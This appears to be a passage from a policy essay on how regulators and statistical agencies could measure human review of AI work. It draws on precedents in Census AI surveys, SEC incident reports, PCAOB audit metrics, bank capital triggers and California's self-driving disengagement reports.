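The choice of what to count can greatly change the review share. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 10,000 scans and flags 1,000 of them, and doctors examine every flagged scan but none of the others. The review share is 100% of flagged scans or 10% of all scans. TikTok users published more than 42 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 200 times as many as the company removed. If leaving a video up counts as a decision, the few million removals that involve a person are a tiny share of the total.

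A single review share for the whole economy would therefore be meaningless, and so would ranking a bank above a hospital. Peirce made a related point when she asked why disclosure rules should "force conformity" on companies that use AI differently. Her objection is a good one against a single form for every listed company, but it is much weaker against a form for health insurers alone, since they do similar work and have similar reasons to refuse a claim.

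But choosing one industry doesn't remove the problem. Snapchat's report gave 2,961 actions that followed notices of illegal content from ordinary users and organisations, while the database contained about 1.76 million. The company may have had a sensible reason for each number. The regulator needs to define the unit with examples that show, for instance, whether acting on one notice about ten posts counts as one action or ten. It also needs to test the definition on real records before relying on the totals.

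Some figures depend less on the unit, including the success rate of appeals and the review times and rejection rates already suggested for developers' filings. Interpreting them still requires knowledge of the industry. A median review time of 1.2 seconds may be plenty for an obvious spam post, but it can't be enough for a doctor to read a patient's file.

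## The case for measurement by statistical agencies

A national statistical agency can ask a bank, a hospital and a bakery the same questions and publish totals without naming any of them. It also usually counts firms rather than decisions, which partly avoids having to compare decisions across industries. For example, the share of hospitals where a person reads every scan would be informative, as would a fall in that share.

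The best argument for using a statistical agency is that its sample can represent the whole economy. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers nearly all employers outside farming. *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses split into six groups. A different group answers every two weeks, so each business answers about four times a year.

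Firms also have less reason to lie to a statistical agency. The questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) states that the law requires the Bureau to keep answers confidential and use them only to produce statistics. A bank that barely checks its AI's work could admit it without alerting customers or regulators. The survey is voluntary, so the bank could also choose not to reply. Some other Census surveys are compulsory, according to *Census Bureau Mandates Three Key Business Surveys for 2026*, but requiring a firm to answer doesn't mean punishing it for what the answer reveals.

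Statistical agencies try to keep their definitions stable, because a trend is hard to read if the survey question keeps changing. But when AI changes quickly, keeping the same question can make it a poor measure, as happened at the Census Bureau.

### What the Census Bureau asks

The Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. A shop that used AI to write one advertisement and an insurer that uses AI to handle most of its claims would both answer yes.

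From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of questions that came closer to measuring delegated work. It asked businesses whether AI had performed a task that an employee used to do, helped with an employee's task, or introduced a new task. Businesses that chose the first option then said whether AI had taken over a small, moderate or large number of tasks.

That measure is very rough, because the Bureau doesn't define "large" and counts tasks without asking how much work each involves. The invented firm whose AI went from writing 10,000 code changes a quarter to 40,000 could give the same answer both times, because writing code changes is still one task. The follow-up question also excludes work that nobody did before AI arrived.

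None of the questions concerns human review of AI's work. The form lists "quality management and control" among its 15 business functions, but the Bureau can use that item only to find out whether firms use AI to check work.

### The new wording of November 2025

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a think tank. The Bureau then asked whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put it at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026.

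The new wording probably accounts for nearly seven points of the 7.3-point jump. Under the old wording, the share had risen by about 0.3 percentage points a month, so two more months would have added roughly half a point. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change as a natural experiment and calls its effect "immediate and dramatic". As EIG pointed out, the old question left out uses such as marketing, accounting and brainstorming.

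The choice of what to count matters about as much. The 18% figure counts a bakery and a national bank equally. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises it to 32%, because large firms use AI more.

These choices can change what people conclude about AI. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that the employment-weighted share had fallen one percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Within months, the Bureau's new question produced an employment-weighted share nearly three times as high. The two estimates may use different methods, but someone deciding whether AI investment was a bubble would have drawn very different conclusions from them.

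A question about human review would be at least as sensitive to wording. Far more firms would probably agree that "a person checks our AI's work" than that "a person read the AI's last report before we sent it out". An agency that later needed to change its wording could spend a few months asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one. Analysts could then estimate how much of any jump in the results came from the change in wording.

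### Eurostat and a survey of executives

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes yearly figures on AI use by firms with at least ten workers. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reported that 20% of these firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Denmark had the highest share at 42%, and Romania the lowest at 5.2%.

Eurostat also breaks AI use down by technology. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the share of firms using AI to analyse written language rose from 6.9% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2025. This breakdown is more informative than a yes-or-no measure of AI use, but it does not show how much of the AI's output people at those firms read.

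The EU's 20% is close to the US figure but not directly comparable, because Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which tend to use AI less. The St. Louis Fed's comparison, which adjusts for the type of question, suggests that US adoption is about the same as adoption in the Netherlands, which is among the highest in Europe.

A survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation and not a statistical agency, found much higher rates of AI use. It asked executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 78% of the US firms and 71% of the British ones used AI. The British share had been 61% in early 2025, according to klementoninvesting's *High hopes*.

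| Survey | Who answers | What the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | US employers of any size | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | US employers of any size | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least ten workers | AI technologies, such as text analysis | 20% |
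| NBER, around the end of 2025 | Executives at US firms | Any AI technology | 78% |
| NBER, around the end of 2025 | Executives at UK firms | Any AI technology | 71% |

The Census Bureau and NBER researchers surveyed US firms at about the same time, but the NBER figure for AI use is more than four times the Census figure. The NBER sample probably contained more large firms, and the executives who responded may have counted uses that other respondents would ignore. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a reader who sees only the headline percentage can't tell which firms were surveyed or what they counted as use.

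### How UK regulators ask about autonomy

None of these surveys appears to measure how much AI work people check. The nearest official equivalent comes from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance. They published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the share of those firms with agents at each level of autonomy:

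- 80% had agents that support people's decisions.
- 46% had agents that act within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have agents at several levels. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

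This is much more useful than asking whether a firm uses AI, but it measures what agents are allowed to do rather than how much work they do. A bank with one rule-following agent counts the same as a bank with a thousand. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reported that ten firms had 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important. If those ten firms stopped checking their agents' work, the survey's percentages would barely change, because they count firms.

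The regulators also asked about controls. Firms commonly required human approval before putting a system into use, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. That is a warning sign about oversight, though these controls apply to whole systems and don't necessarily involve anyone reading individual outputs.

The 2024 edition also contains a figure of 2%, which could mislead someone looking for a trend. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found fully autonomous decision-making in 2% of AI *use cases*, while the 2026 figure is 2% of *firms*. If 100 firms each had 50 use cases, one of them fully autonomous, the result would be 2% by use case and 100% by firm. Even use cases are hard to count. According to the AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a member of the Bank's advisory group on AI noted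 at a June meeting that firms define them inconsistently.

Regulators know their industry well enough to ask about trades and payments in more detail than a general survey can. But they can also punish the firms that answer, so a bank has a reason to overstate how tightly it controls its agents. The sample isn't representative either. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

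### Proposals for new questions

Current proposals for better official data mostly concern jobs and spending. In September 2026, the Census Bureau sought approval to repeat its longer set of AI questions. It also wants to move questions on generative AI and on how AI affects the number of employees into the regular survey, and to add one on how AI affects new employees. The Foundation for American Innovation, in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, asked the Bureau to collect data on AI investment.

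A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require better federal data on how AI affects the labour market, better forecasts for the occupations most likely to be affected, and more transparency when AI is a substantial factor in certain mass layoffs. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described these requirements in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) but didn't mention human review.

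A question about review would serve the bill's purpose, because checking AI's work is becoming a job in itself. Anthropic's staff spend a growing share of their AI sessions setting up and supervising agents. If the same is happening in accounting or law, people planning training courses would want to know.

### Two questions an agency could ask

The following questions would fit on a form like the Census Bureau's:

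1. Think of the business function in which AI does the most work. In the last two weeks, about how much of the finished work in that function did AI produce, with an employee setting the task but not carrying out the steps? *(None; less than a quarter; a quarter to a half; more than half; do not know)*
2. Think of the last ten pieces of work that AI produced in that function. How many did a person open and examine before the business used them? Do not count work that somebody approved without opening. *(None; 1 to 3; 4 to 6; 7 to 9; all ten; do not know)*

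The owner of a five-person design studio could probably say from memory how much work the studio delegates to AI and how much of that work people review. A finance director at an insurer with 5,000 employees would know which departments use AI and the company's policy on checking its output, but would have to ask someone in the department about the last ten outputs. This is feasible because that person can look up ten recent items instead of guessing an average for the year.

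However, the finance director may not know about all the AI the firm uses. In MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of workers said that employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. Knowledge of bought-in systems is also limited. Lewis Silkin reported that 77% of firms in the UK survey relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI from outside suppliers.

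Nobody answering the form could say how carefully a colleague had read each output, or how many errors everyone had missed. The answers would also depend on whether respondents took "piece of work" to mean a chatbot reply or a 40-page report. The Bureau tests new questions on people before using them, which should expose some of this confusion. A high share of "do not know" answers would still be worth publishing, since it would suggest that many managers don't know how much of their AI's work anyone checks.

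The same MH&L News article has evidence that people will answer such questions. In a survey from a foundation linked to the US Chamber of Commerce, 6% of small-business workers who use AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The respondents were workers, who may know more than their managers about what actually happens.

### Slowness and lack of detail

Official statistics are slow to start. The US Office of Management and Budget approved the Census Bureau's plan for its longer set of AI questions on 29 May 2025, on condition that the Bureau submit the final wording after testing, according to the change request for the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*. The Bureau announced the results nearly a year later, on 7 May 2026, in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Anthropic's automation index rose steeply in about half that time.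 Similarly, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on survey findings from 2024 while regulators worked on the survey's 2026 edition.

Much of the delay comes from adding a question, though. The Bureau publishes answers to its regular questions every two weeks, so a question about review would yield frequent figures once it was on the main form. AI use also seems to change more slowly in the wider economy than at an AI developer. From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of US firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

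Agencies can also ask firms about their plans. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. Asking firms whether they plan to cut human review might therefore give some warning of cuts, if firms predict their review as well as they predicted their adoption.

Lack of detail is a more serious problem. The Census form takes about 20 minutes and encourages respondents to estimate, so it can't collect defect rates or review times from company logs. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which the Foundation for American Innovation wants to expand, is compulsory, so the Bureau could use it to ask large firms for counts from their own records.

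Sample size is another limit. An estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen firms that use AI would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. If 18% of firms use AI, the Bureau would need about 5,600 replies to reach 1,000 that do. Getting that many replies is easy for the country as a whole, but much harder for a single industry in a single state.

Official surveys would not be a good way to monitor the leading AI developers, however large the sample. There are so few of these developers that publishing a separate total for them might reveal one company's answers, which the law forbids. The Bureau also promises firms confidentiality, which encourages them to answer honestly but would prevent it from warning a safety regulator if a developer reported that nobody checked its agents' work.

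Regulators could still use the totals as a benchmark. Suppose an insurer tells its regulator that people examine 20% of its AI's claims decisions. Today the regulator has little to compare that figure with. If an official survey showed that people examined at least 70% at most insurers, the regulator would know to inspect this one first.

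## What financial reporting shows

Companies report their finances to investors and regulators under their own names, whereas statistical agencies promise to keep firms' answers confidential. Investors may sell a company's shares because of the figures it reports, and regulators may close it down. Financial reporting rules have a long record, including some conspicuous failures, so they are useful evidence on whether regular reports on human review of AI work would do any good.

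### Quarterly and current reports

Companies listed in the United States have traditionally filed Form 10-Q with the SEC after each of the first three quarters of the year, and the longer Form 10-K after the year ends. They file Form 8-K, the current report that ARI wants to imitate, within days of an event that investors shouldn't have to wait to hear about, such as a bankruptcy, a large acquisition or a change of auditor. An 8-K covers only the event that prompted it. With 10-Qs, investors can compare the same line of the accounts from one quarter to the next, which can reveal a gradual decline that never produced a newsworthy event.

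Using both quarterly and current reports would suit AI too. Quarterly reports would show if the share of AI work that humans review fell by two percentage points a month, and a current report would disclose a decision to let agents change production code without approval.

Quarterly accounts are useful only because companies report in dollars, under common accounting rules, and outside accountants check the books. An accounting firm audits the annual figures but only "reviews" the quarterly ones, mostly by questioning managers and looking for unusual changes in the numbers. Professional standards define "audit" and "review", so investors know how thoroughly the numbers were checked. Human review of AI work has no such standard, and outsiders don't routinely audit the records of that review.

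### Four business days after a cyberattack

In December 2023, the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the events that call for an 8-K. Under the new Item 1.05, a company that decides an incident is material must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days. A breakdown of human review at an AI developer would resemble a cyber incident in that outsiders couldn't see it and the company would rather not publicise it.

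Few companies have filed reports of material cybersecurity incidents. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 by 11 February 2025, out of several thousand listed companies. Ten months later, *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a study of share prices, had a sample of 54. The low numbers may mean that few incidents were material, or that companies were reluctant to call them material.

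The four days run from the company's own decision that an incident is material. ARI's deadline would run from discovery, which leaves less room for delay. Most companies that filed did so quickly anyway. In the first 100 days of the rule, they took an average of 5.45 business days from detecting the incident, according to Debevoise (2024). Over the first year or so, the average was 7.88 days and the median 4.5, so a few slow filers raised the average. But these figures leave out any company that wrongly decided its incident wasn't material and didn't report it.

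Companies also had trouble deciding which incidents to report under the new item. In early 2024, several filed under Item 1.05 but said the incident had had no material impact. SEC staff responded in May by asking companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 41 companies had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 of them under Item 8.01.

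The SEC doesn't want companies to judge materiality by money alone. Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* lists other factors that SEC staff have stressed, including lawsuits, investigations, and damage to a company's reputation, competitiveness and customer relations. These factors are sensible, but two companies with the same incident could weigh them honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

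Opinions differ on how useful the filings are. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) criticized companies for giving only the bare minimum of detail, though they reported quickly. Greenberg Traurig was more positive about recent filings, which contained more about the affected systems and data than the first ones. A company may not know much after four days. The bank River Financial amended its filing of 25 June 2026 three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide.

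Each Item 1.05 filing describes one event, so the rule needs a definition of that event but not a common unit. Such an event would be difficult to define for AI review. A break-in happens at a particular time, whereas the share of work that humans review may drift from 60% to 30% without anyone deciding that it should. Unless a regulator set a numerical threshold for "material change", each developer would have to judge when the drift had become worth reporting.

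### How closely senior auditors supervise

The closest precedent for AI review statistics comes from auditing. In a typical audit, junior staff do much of the routine testing while managers and partners supervise them and review their work, roughly as an engineer does with a team of AI agents. Investors rely on supervision in audits but can't see how much of it takes place.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, regulates the firms that audit listed companies. On 21 November 2024, it adopted rules that would have required these firms to publish figures on supervision. PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) describes a problem similar to that with developers' voluntary figures. Many of the largest audit firms already published some statistics, but they used different definitions, changed them from year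 to year, disclosed almost nothing about individual audits, and could stop publishing at any time.

The rules covered eight areas. Any firm that audited at least one of the larger listed companies would have reported annual figures for its whole practice. For six of the areas, it would also have reported figures for each audit of such a company. The last column of the table lists what may be the nearest equivalent for people who review AI output.

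| Metric | What the audit firm would have reported | Nearest equivalent for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Their share of all audit hours | Hours of human review, relative to the volume of output |
| Workload | Average weekly hours of partners and managers, by quarter | Outputs per reviewer per week |
| Training | Average hours of training a year | Training in how to check AI work |
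| Experience | Years at an accounting firm | Reviewers' years in the field |
| Industry experience | Years of work in the client's industry | Reviewers' experience of the kind of work they check |
| Retention (whole firm only) | How many senior people stayed | How many reviewers stayed |
| Allocation of hours | Share of the work done before and after the client's year-end | Share of review done before the output goes into use |
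| Restatements (whole firm only) | Audited accounts that clients later had to correct | Escaped defects |

Partner and manager involvement is the measure most like a review statistic. It is the share of an audit's total hours worked by partners and managers. The PCAOB reasoned that a low share might leave them too little time to supervise junior staff and weigh their judgements.

The formula is based on seniority, not supervision, so an hour a partner spends meeting the client counts the same as an hour spent reading a junior's work. It also leaves out the engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor outside the team who evaluates the team's most important judgements before the firm issues its report. The PCAOB considered the reviewer's hours too few to matter, and existing rules didn't treat the reviewer as part of the team.

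AI would badly distort this metric. Suppose it replaced 4,000 of the 8,000 hours that junior staff spent on the audit above. The total would fall to 6,000 hours and the senior share would rise from 20% to 33%, even though partners and managers worked the same hours and had the AI's work to check as well. The PCAOB's formula counts only hours worked by people, so a version for delegated work has to include what the AI produced in the denominator.

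### The argument over the metrics

Investors' groups broadly supported the plan. Audit firms accepted some of the figures for whole firms but generally opposed publishing figures for individual audits, mainly because they thought outsiders would misread them. A complicated audit needs more supervision than a simple one, and a high share of senior hours could mean that the team had run into trouble. The firms argued that only a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its auditor, knows enough to interpret the figures.

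The PCAOB accepted that some of the numbers were ambiguous. It avoided the name "audit quality indicators" because nobody can directly measure qualities such as professional scepticism. But it expected readers to use the metrics mostly to spot unusual audits, which takes less precision than ranking firms. It also let firms explain each metric in up to 1,000 characters. PricewaterhouseCoopers had already drafted a statement that it might attach to each of its firm-wide figures, saying it did not believe the metrics necessarily indicated audit quality.

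Opponents of an earlier rule, which made audit firms publicly name the partner in charge of each audit, similarly predicted that nobody would use the information. In 2023, people searched the data more than 333,000 times. That is decent evidence of demand, though it doesn't show that anyone chose a better auditor as a result.

The two sides also disagreed about costs. The PCAOB thought they were manageable because firms already added up audit hours for an existing form. Critics replied that some firms had moved away from recording time, especially on fixed-fee audits, and that publishing hours might pressure auditors to cut them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, warned that the rules might drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement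 metrics* (2025). The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents audit firms, told the SEC that the PCAOB had done too little economic analysis.

The PCAOB did make concessions, dropping four of the 11 areas it had first proposed and adding one on training. Two of the dropped areas would have been particularly relevant to AI: how many hours auditors spent on the riskiest parts of an audit, and what a firm found when it checked its own audits. Commenters had objected that dividing hours between parts of an audit would be subjective. A regulator who asked how much human review went to the riskiest AI outputs could expect the same objection.

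### Adoption and withdrawal

The PCAOB can't put a rule into effect until the SEC approves it. It sent the metrics to the SEC on 22 November 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office. In January 2025, the SEC gave itself until 11 March to begin deciding on them, but the PCAOB withdrew the metrics on 11 February, along with a second set of reporting rules. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records these dates and gives no reason for the withdrawal.

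The PCAOB withdrew the rules after talks with the SEC and wanted to be sure the new commission would support any final rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025). Both sets of rules stayed on its agenda at the time, but Ho (2025), in *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, doubted that revised versions would appear within four years. The AICPA called the decision to withdraw the rules "the right one".

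The metrics therefore never produced any data, and nobody can say whether they would have improved audits. The PCAOB had published a paper on possible indicators in 2015, drawing on ideas from a US Treasury committee in 2008, yet the rules lasted less than three months. Their supporters also started with advantages that AI review lacks. The regulator already existed and could inspect audit firms' records. Auditors used a common unit, the hour, and professional standards set out what a supervising partner had to do. The closest equivalent for AI review is code-approval software, which already records who approved a change and when. This might make some figures easy to collect.

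### Whether senior time makes audits better

The metrics would have been useful only if greater involvement by senior auditors was associated with better audits. The PCAOB cited several studies suggesting that it is, but the best evidence is less clear-cut.

In *The Economics of Audit Production*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) used confidential data and found that audits were more effective when experienced team members other than the lead partner, such as managers, directors and other partners, spent more time on them. More time from the lead partner was not associated with more effective audits. Audits were also more effective when the team did more of the work before the final phase. Most of the characteristics associated with better audits also made them more expensive for the client.

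These are associations, so they don't prove that extra manager hours cause better audits. But managers usually work more with the details than the lead partner does, so their checking could plausibly catch more.

*Does Engagement Partners' Effort Affect Audit Quality?* (Kim, 2021) found a modest benefit from partners' time in South Korea, using the partner hours that audit firms recorded for 6,340 sets of annual accounts from 2014 to 2017. Kim judged quality by unusual accruals, which are gaps between a company's reported profit and its cash flow that normal business doesn't explain. When partners' share of audit time was ten percentage points higher, unusual accruals were about 0.003 lower, a small difference given that the middle half of the companies ranged from −0.044 to 0.039. Accruals are also a rather indirect sign of a good audit.

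If Aobdia and colleagues are right, the PCAOB was right to include managers but may have made a mistake by combining them with partners in one percentage. A firm could have raised its percentage by adding hours from the lead partner, which on this evidence would have done little for the audit. Some commenters had asked for separate figures, but the PCAOB decided that the split wasn't worth the complexity. For AI, the finding is a reason to report who reviewed the work. An hour from an engineer who works on the code every day may be more useful than an hour from a director who signs off the release, and a total of "human review hours" wouldn't show the difference.

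### When a falling ratio forces action

Unlike the rules described so far, US banking law obliges someone to act on a bad number. Every three months, banks send regulators a call report, a standard form that lists their loans, deposits, income and capital. Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank paid its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund do. Under a system called prompt corrective action, in place since the early 1990s, a bank faces more severe consequences as its capital ratios fall.

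The table gives the general thresholds that have applied since 2015. The first three ratios compare different kinds of capital with the bank's risk-adjusted assets. The leverage ratio is not adjusted for risk. A bank must pass all four tests to stay in either of the top two categories.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
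| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by forcing a sale of shares or a merger |
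| Critically undercapitalised | — | — | — | — | Regulators normally close the bank within 90 days |

The last category uses a different test, tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets. In 2008, the thresholds for Tier 1 capital were lower and there was no separate test for common equity.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in risk-adjusted assets and $85 million in total capital, a ratio of 8.5%. If it writes off $10 million of bad loans, the ratio falls to about 7.6%, and the bank has to produce a plan whether or not its regulator is worried. Congress wanted this requirement to be automatic because regulators had been too lenient. A 1991 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of 72 cases.

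### Two banking crises

The system looked successful until the financial crisis. The number of banks in the undercapitalised categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though GAO attributed part of the decline to a strong economy. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion.

GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. The losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as at failed banks that had never gone through it. Regulators still thought the rules had encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

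The main weakness was that capital falls late, because borrowers miss payments first and the bank may then take months to record the loss. GAO had noticed this lag in its 1991 study, before the system existed, and *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, repeated the warning in 1996. Measures of bad loans and ready cash gave better warning. One simulation suggested that a trigger based on bad loans would have cut the fund's losses by more than 25%, according to *Clock's running out to fix prompt corrective action*, an opinion article in American Banker. That estimate comes from replaying a known crisis, and banks would probably have behaved differently under a different rule.

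Regulators often had earlier warnings, so late figures were only part of the problem. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital fell below the threshold.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in a similar way in 2023, but faster. Its reported capital put it in the top category, so prompt corrective action did not require any intervention. The bank had lost heavily on bonds as interest rates rose, but the rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Hewlett (2023), California's bank regulator, told the Senate that depositors started withdrawals totalling $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, within 24 hours. The state closed the bank on 10 March.

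That run happened too fast for any quarterly report to capture, but supervisors had seen weaknesses earlier. They didn't downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022, ABA Banking Journal reported. The Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors, but admitted that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. GAO again recommended triggers based on something other than capital, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*.

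AI review figures are far from ready to support automatic rules like these. The law defines bank capital, every US bank measures it in dollars, and examiners can inspect the loans behind it. The review share has no legal definition, common unit or agreed safe level. More capital almost always makes depositors safer, but a higher review share may only mean that people spend less time on each review.

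The review share would give an earlier warning than capital does, because it would fall as soon as people checked less of the work, probably well before the resulting errors came to light. But the failed banks on the watch lists show that an early warning achieves little when regulators are free to ignore it.

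## What safety reporting shows

Safety regulators usually have to count things that are harder to define than a bank's capital. California's rules on self-driving cars may be the closest precedent for statistics on human review of AI work, because regulators there have counted how often a person had to take over from the machine.

### Counting takeovers in California

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a car leaving autonomous mode because its technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published each company's count with its mileage.

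In the year to November 2019, Waymo, Google's sister company, reported one disengagement for every 13,219 miles. The Chinese company Baidu reported one for every 18,050 miles, up from about 206 the year before. Baidu's 2019 figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles, so the rates are weak evidence that Baidu had the better car or had improved it nearly ninetyfold in a year.

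Another problem, besides the small numbers, was that each company decided for itself whether safety had required a test driver to take over. If a driver took over because a cyclist wobbled ahead of the car, for example, that judgment depended on what the car would have done next. One company might report the event, while another might judge it a mere precaution and leave it out.

The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's new regulations that the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's actual definition was narrower. If the DMV could read its own definition so broadly, companies could easily have disagreed about what it covered too.

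Companies could also improve their figures by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 20,000 miles on motorways and one every 2,000 miles in cities. If it drives half its miles on each, it averages one disengagement about every 3,600 miles. If it drives 90% of its miles on motorways, the average rises to about 10,500 miles, almost three times as many, even though the car has not changed.

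Using miles as the unit didn't make the companies comparable, even though a mile is far clearer than "an AI output". A review statistic therefore needs a denominator that separates easy work from hard work. Otherwise, a firm could lower its rate of rejected outputs by adding trivial tasks to the work it delegates.

The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announced more than nine million test miles for the year to November 2025, but that total excluded private roads, other states and simulations. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, so a car could drop out of the statistics when it began carrying the public.

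The DMV warned that it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies. In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog treated the disengagements as evidence that the cars still needed human drivers. It may have been right, but a takeover also shows that the human driver was paying attention. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would have looked worse than one that told them to wait.

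The same could happen to people who review AI output. If a regulator treated a high rejection rate as a bad sign, managers would have a reason to discourage rejections. If it treated a low rate as a bad sign, reviewers might start rejecting sound work. The share of planted faults that reviewers catch is easier to interpret, because a higher share is better if the faults stay equally hard to find.

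### What California counts now

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report several narrower kinds of event, along with crashes and the miles their cars travel.

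One of these is a system failure while a human is at the wheel. It counts only if the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies asked for this measure, arguing that the old one included routine takeovers. The new measure should penalise cautious drivers less, but a car whose parts all work might still misjudge a junction, and a company could argue that this was not a malfunction.

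Hard braking is less open to dispute. As the DMV described the proposal in February, braking would count as hard if a test car slowed at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's sensors can establish all of that without anyone deciding who was at fault. For delegated work, the nearest equivalent might be an AI-written code change that somebody later reversed, since the software logs the reversal whether or not anyone admits a mistake.

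Driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so companies report when a car gets stuck instead. Reviewers of AI work may also need a different measure. If agents start to work without anyone watching, the number of human interventions will fall to zero no matter how well or badly the agents perform.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also describes powers to limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. This lets officials respond to a worrying number without suspending the company's permit. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer's agents from one kind of task until the developer had enough people to check that work.

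### Counting crashes instead

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or the more limited systems that assist a driver. Companies have less freedom over what to count when they report outcomes like these, because a crash often involves another driver and leaves a damaged car and an insurance claim.

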